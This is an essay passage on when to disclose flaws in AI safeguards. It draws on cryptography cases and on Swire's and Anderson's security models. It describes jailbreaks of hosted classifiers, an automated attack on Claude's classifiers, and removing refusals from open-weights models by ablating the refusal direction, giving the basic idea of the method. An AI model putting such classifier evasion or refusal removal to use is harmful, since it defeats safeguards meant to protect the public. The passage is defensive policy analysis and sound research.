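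All three premises held for HAWK. The published design contained no secret keys, and an outsider with a new tool found a flaw that two rounds of reviewers had missed. The designers lost years of work when the scheme was withdrawn, but the withdrawal harmed no users because nobody was using it. Public review had caught worse flaws before. Anthropic mentions SIKE, a candidate in an earlier NIST competition that turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop.

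### Publishing a design and publishing an attack

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, before telling the public. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure. The finder reports a flaw privately, then publishes it after allowing time for a fix.

The weaknesses announced in December 2026 needed more caution, because people were already relying on the cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI reported them to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld even the exact dates of discovery. NIST's newer post-quantum standards already offered a fix, because they use different mathematics without these weaknesses, but replacing cryptography is slow. The two companies had expected to take several years to switch their own systems, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Publishing the attacks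 before other organisations had switched would help attackers more than defenders.

If the weaknesses affect encryption, switching will also not protect messages that somebody has already intercepted and stored. Cryptographers then have the same problem as developers of open-weights models, who cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

None of this is a reason to keep designs secret or to stop looking for flaws. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) calls responsible disclosure essential when a discovery threatens systems in use, but distinguishes it from slowing the research. Adversaries may make the same discoveries, and nobody can count on keeping mathematics within one country or a few AI companies.

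AI developers can make the same distinction between disclosing a design and disclosing an attack. A company can explain how its classifier works while keeping a working jailbreak private, and an outside researcher can publish a jailbreak for a classifier whose design is secret.

### What disclosure costs without a key

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, argue that AI developers should learn from the security field's experience with openness, an approach they call security by transparency. They say that relying on secrecy gives designers a false sense of security and tends to weaken designs in the long run. But they accept that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, and they do not ask anyone to disclose every detail.

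Hall and colleagues also acknowledge that developers often train an AI system on a measure that stands in for what the developers really want, and that people who know the measure can satisfy it without doing what it stands for. For example, a provider wants to block harmful answers, but its software blocks answers that a classifier scores highly, so an attacker looks for a harmful answer that scores low. They grant that disclosing such a measure can make the system less useful, and say they know of no good analogue in security research. But they add that a reviewer who can't see the measure will have a seriously incomplete understanding of the system.

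The claim about security research seems too strong. Spam filters and malware scanners have always had this problem, and so did the model that identifies file types for Gmail, whose public weights helped researchers find which bytes to change. Ciphers are different, because knowing that AES is supposed to make text unreadable does not help anyone read it. Classifiers around AI models are more like spam filters than ciphers, and spam filter designers have good reason to keep some details secret.

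Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on privacy and computer security at the White House, developed a general way to weigh such costs. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, began with two slogans that seem to contradict each other. Computer scientists say that there is no security through obscurity, while a famous wartime slogan warned that "loose lips sink ships". Both can be good advice, because disclosure has two separate effects. It may show attackers a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and it may teach defenders how to fix the weakness or alert more of them to it. The combinations give four cases:

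| | Defenders gain little | Defenders gain a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers gain little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Attackers gain a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

The design of AES belongs under "open source", and the sailing date of a troopship under "military". When critics on a security mailing list objected to the paper, Swire (2004) replied in *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* that it could be framed as a question about how far Kerckhoffs's assumption generalises.

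How well secrecy protects a defense depends largely on how often an attacker can try. Secrecy protects a military base much better than a firewall, because soldiers storming the base may get only one chance to discover a hidden trap, while a hacker can easily probe the firewall thousands of times, learn something from each attempt and tell others.

A hosted classifier falls between the two. The automated attack on Claude's classifiers was cheap, so secrecy alone would not have protected them for long, but the researchers were using accounts exempt from bans. An attacker who keeps losing accounts has fewer chances to learn, and hiding the classifier's weights then gives real protection. Publishing the general method weakens that protection much less than publishing the weights would, since the attack required hardly any knowledge of the design.

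A developer that releases a model's weights has already disclosed the model's refusal training, so disclosing that safeguard does no further harm. Researchers can still decide whether to publish an attack, or an explanation of the model that would lead to one.

### Whether attackers or defenders find more

Outsiders do find flaws in AI safeguards, but disclosure helps hostile outsiders as well as friendly ones. The security engineer Ross Anderson proved in 2002 that, under certain assumptions, disclosure helps both equally, so openness makes a system neither more nor less secure. His *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* explains the proof and the many ways its assumptions can fail.

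Testers find the most obvious flaws first, and each remaining flaw takes longer to find. In a large program, after *t* hours of testing and fixing, the probability of a security failure in the next hour is roughly

K/t,

where K depends on how good the code was to begin with. If K is 1, then 10,000 hours of testing produce a program that takes an attacker about 10,000 hours to break.

Now suppose that the company hides the source code from testers and attackers alike, which makes every flaw five times as hard to find. The testers' 10,000 hours achieve only as much as 2,000 hours with the code. The program therefore has more flaws left in it, but the attacker also works at a fifth of the speed and still needs 10,000 hours. If hiding the code makes flaws λ times as hard to find, the failure rate is

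K / (λ × t/λ) = K/t,

and λ cancels out.

A company could do better by showing the code to its own testers and hiding it from everyone else. The rate would then be K/(λt), and the attacker in the example would need 50,000 hours. Anderson thought this advantage would soon disappear in commercial software, because a few dozen paid testers do far less testing than the tens of thousands of outsiders who try a product before its full release. AI may change this, because a provider can now run automated attacks on its own classifiers continuously, using weights that outsiders can't access.

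The theorem assumes that a system has many independent flaws, that people find them at random, and that the designers fix each one immediately. Anderson did not think real systems met these conditions. The theorem is useful because it directs attention to the differences that could favour one side.

Flaws in AI safeguards are unlikely to be independent, so finding one can lead to others. Anderson describes the processors that banks use to protect customers' PINs, which had received little outside attention for some 20 years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Refusal training failed in a similar way when one method of bypassing it worked on all 13 models that Arditi and colleagues tested. For a hosted model, related flaws can also help the defender, since retraining a classifier on one jailbreak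 may stop others that use the same trick.

People do not search for flaws at random either. In Anderson's experience, evaluators paid by the vendor often find far fewer flaws than the people who attack a system after its release. When Sky TV began to encrypt the channel that showed *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany could no longer watch it legally and worked hard to break the encryption. This supports the cryptographers' view that designers need outsiders. Similarly, outside experts found universal jailbreaks that participants in Anthropic's bounty programme had missed.

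When a system has many flaws that are each hard to find, the attacker has the advantage because one flaw is enough. Suppose a system has a million flaws and each would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker will find one after about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, or one in a thousand, and will probably miss the one the attacker found. Language models may be like this, because there are so many ways to word a request. Public scrutiny would then keep turning up jailbreaks without making the next one much harder to find, unless each fix blocked a large group of related jailbreaks.

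### Whether anyone can install the fix

Hosted models do well on the premise that designers can fix flaws. The provider can replace a classifier for every user at once.

The case for public disclosure is weaker for a hosted model. Swire concludes that public disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them, when nobody can reach only the friendly ones, and when nobody has the authority to order them to install a defense. A hosted model has one main defender, its provider, which is easy to reach and controls all the servers. A private report gives the provider almost everything a public one would, although other companies with similar classifiers could learn from publication.

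Providers may still need some pressure to fix flaws. Anderson cites a finding that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe software, on average, the eighth time customers reported them. He also describes vendors who corrected flaws only after bad publicity on television. If the people who find flaws never publish them, a company can put off an expensive fix indefinitely.

Developers of open-weights models can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, however much pressure the developers are under. Part of the reason is that some users don't want the fix. People install security updates on their laptops because the flaws put them at risk, but someone who wants a model to write attack code is not at risk from its weak refusals and will not download a version with stronger ones. The potential victims, such as a bank's customers, have no access to the attacker's copy.

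Swire's conditions are therefore misleading here. An open-weights model has thousands of independent operators whom no one can command. In his account, this favours disclosure, but only if the operators want the defense. Some do, such as a company that runs a customer chatbot on the model and might switch to a version that resists a newly published jailbreak. Removing the refusal direction does not threaten that company, though, because its customers cannot edit the weights.

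Anderson summarises an argument by the security researcher Eric Rescorla that publishing and fixing flaws could do more harm than good even for ordinary software. If a program has very many unrelated flaws, fixing one hardly makes it safer, but publishing it makes every unpatched copy trivial to attack. Other researchers disputed this and argued for faster disclosure or greater liability for vendors. Their proposals assume that vendors under pressure will fix flaws and customers will install the fixes, but an attacker's copy of a released model stays unfixed.

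Hall and colleagues cite Sam Marks's suggestion, which draws on Jeff Kaufman, that AI may be more like biosecurity than computer security because its flaws are similarly hard to fix. A biologist who discovers how to make a virus resist a vaccine has no quick way to restore everyone's immunity, so publishing the method could be reckless even if the research was sound. The comparison suits released weights much better than hosted models.

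### Was it right to publish refusal ablation?

In their paper on the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues admitted that their method made it slightly easier to remove a model's refusals. But people already knew how to do this by further training, so the researchers did not think they had substantially changed the risk of releasing weights. They thought the models of 2024 posed a fairly low risk of misuse, but expected this to change as models improved. They wanted a scientific consensus on how weak the safeguards were, so that policymakers and other researchers could take that weakness into account.

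The publication of ablation gave attackers a cheaper way to remove refusals, but the saving mattered little because one person can pay for the work and share the result with everyone. Attackers benefited more from the convenience, since software soon automated the whole procedure. The number of models on Hugging Face with refusals removed by ablation has grown about tenfold since 2024. This increase overstates the effect of publication, because some of the models' makers would no doubt have used further training if ablation had not been available.

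Someone else would probably have found the method before long. It needs only two averages and a subtraction, and researchers had already found directions for other properties of text. If so, the paper made the attack available sooner, but it would have become available anyway. Research on ordinary software suggests something similar. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compares flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner, spread faster and reach more potential targets, but it did not change the total number of attacks.

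For ordinary software, delaying disclosure by a few weeks can give people time to install a fix. A delay would not have helped here, because no fix could reach the released models, and the models available for download would have been more capable by the time the method was disclosed. The researchers were a little like HAWK's reviewers, because they exposed the weakness before its most dangerous uses were possible.

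Defenders learned that refusal was concentrated in a part of the model that was easy to find and remove. This gave researchers a specific attack to train against, though the resulting defenses have had modest success. It also helped explain why some odd strings of characters make a model comply. Most importantly, it gave developers and governments a convincing and inexpensive demonstration that they could not rely on refusals in a model whose weights were public.

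Demonstrating a weakness can be valuable even when it is too late to protect the systems affected. Hall and colleagues describe how companies and governments once published sensitive records with the names removed, believing that this protected the people in them, although critics had long doubted it. During the 2000s, researchers identified people in such records, including data from AOL and Netflix, and organisations began to take the danger seriously. Nobody could withdraw the data already in circulation, but organisations now seem less willing to publish such records.

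It is hard to tell whether publishing refusal ablation made developers similarly careful about which models they release. OpenAI planned for the removal of gpt-oss's refusals, but it tested the model by training it further, which was already a known danger before 2024.

On balance, the decision to publish looks right. The weights were already public, another method existed, and the models were not yet very dangerous. These reasons would not justify publishing every attack. Suppose a developer has released a highly capable model with a defense that costs $1 million to remove, and a researcher finds a way to remove it for $5. Attackers would have no other cheap method, and nobody could repair the released copies, so publishing the working details would help attackers a great deal and defenders very little. The researcher could still tell the developer and announce that the defense had failed.

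### Review behind closed doors

An AI provider can also let outsiders examine a safeguard without making everything about it public. Companies already hire independent auditors to examine ordinary software, and often promise in advance to publish the auditors' report. An AI provider could give reviewers its classifier's weights, rules and training data under a confidentiality agreement. In the terms of Anderson's theorem, the reviewers would search for flaws at full speed, while attackers without that access would still search at a fraction of it.

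The developer of an open-weights model would benefit most from such a review before release. It could then still strengthen the safeguard, remove a dangerous ability or decide not to publish the weights, much as HAWK's designers could still withdraw their scheme. Reviewers should be able to edit the weights, because attackers will edit them once the model is public.

A successful attack in a confidential review proves that the safeguard can fail. An unsuccessful one proves much less. Suppose that reviewers pick 3,000 attacks at random from a large collection and the safeguard stops them all. If one attack in a thousand worked, the probability of this result would be

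0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

so the reviewers can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in a thousand. An attacker who made 10,000 attempts at a rate just below that would still succeed nearly ten times. The calculation also covers only attacks like those in the collection, and a real attacker will look for a different kind.

Anderson notes that one person may test a program until it seems very reliable, only for a second tester to find several bugs quickly. In a confidential review, two teams with different methods may therefore find more flaws than a single team given twice as long. But such a review will never involve as many people as a public one, and the company usually chooses who takes part.

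Readers of the published report have to trust both the reviewers and the company, because they cannot repeat the tests and may not know whether the company has changed the safeguard afterward. Hall and colleagues point out that people rely on institutions this way all the time, since hardly anyone can personally check a bridge or a medicine. But bridge inspectors know roughly what loads to expect, while safeguard reviewers have to anticipate people who are looking for whatever the reviewers missed.

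The report can at least be clear about its limits. Hall and colleagues want AI developers to adopt the security field's practice of writing down which threats a system does not protect against. The developer of an open-weights model could state in one sentence that refusal training does not stop anyone who can edit the weights. A provider could say whether it had tested its classifier against automated attacks, and how many queries those attacks were allowed. Customers and regulators learn a good deal from such statements, while attackers learn little they could not guess.

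Researchers who publish an attack can also leave out the details that make it work. Davies and colleagues did so with the automated attack on hosted classifiers, and engineers who tried to rebuild it had difficulty. This gave only partial protection, because readers of such a paper still learn that such an attack is possible and that searching for it is worth the money.

An outsider can sometimes check a result without learning the method. In July Anthropic announced an attack on a weakened version of LEA, a cipher for small devices, before publishing the details. The attack recovers the key in under an hour on a desktop computer. A sceptic could encrypt the texts the attack needs with a random key and ask Anthropic to find the key. A researcher with a jailbreak for a hosted model could offer a similar test, in which a referee picks the harmful questions and sees the model's answers but not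 the prompts. This would prove that the jailbreak worked, but other researchers still couldn't judge whether the provider's fix had removed the underlying weakness or only blocked a particular wording.

Companies also have an interest in what reviewers leave out. Hall and colleagues report that AI developers have instructed some researchers to redact parts of their findings, and that the terms of service of many AI products forbid or discourage the testing needed to find flaws. A reader of a redacted report cannot tell whether a missing passage would have helped criminals or embarrassed the company. An agreed publication date makes it harder for a company to delay bad news, though Anderson recalls a vendor that spent the entire grace period arguing over which department was to blame. Waiting until that date makes sense only if the company can use the time to fix something, as it can with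 a hosted or unreleased model.
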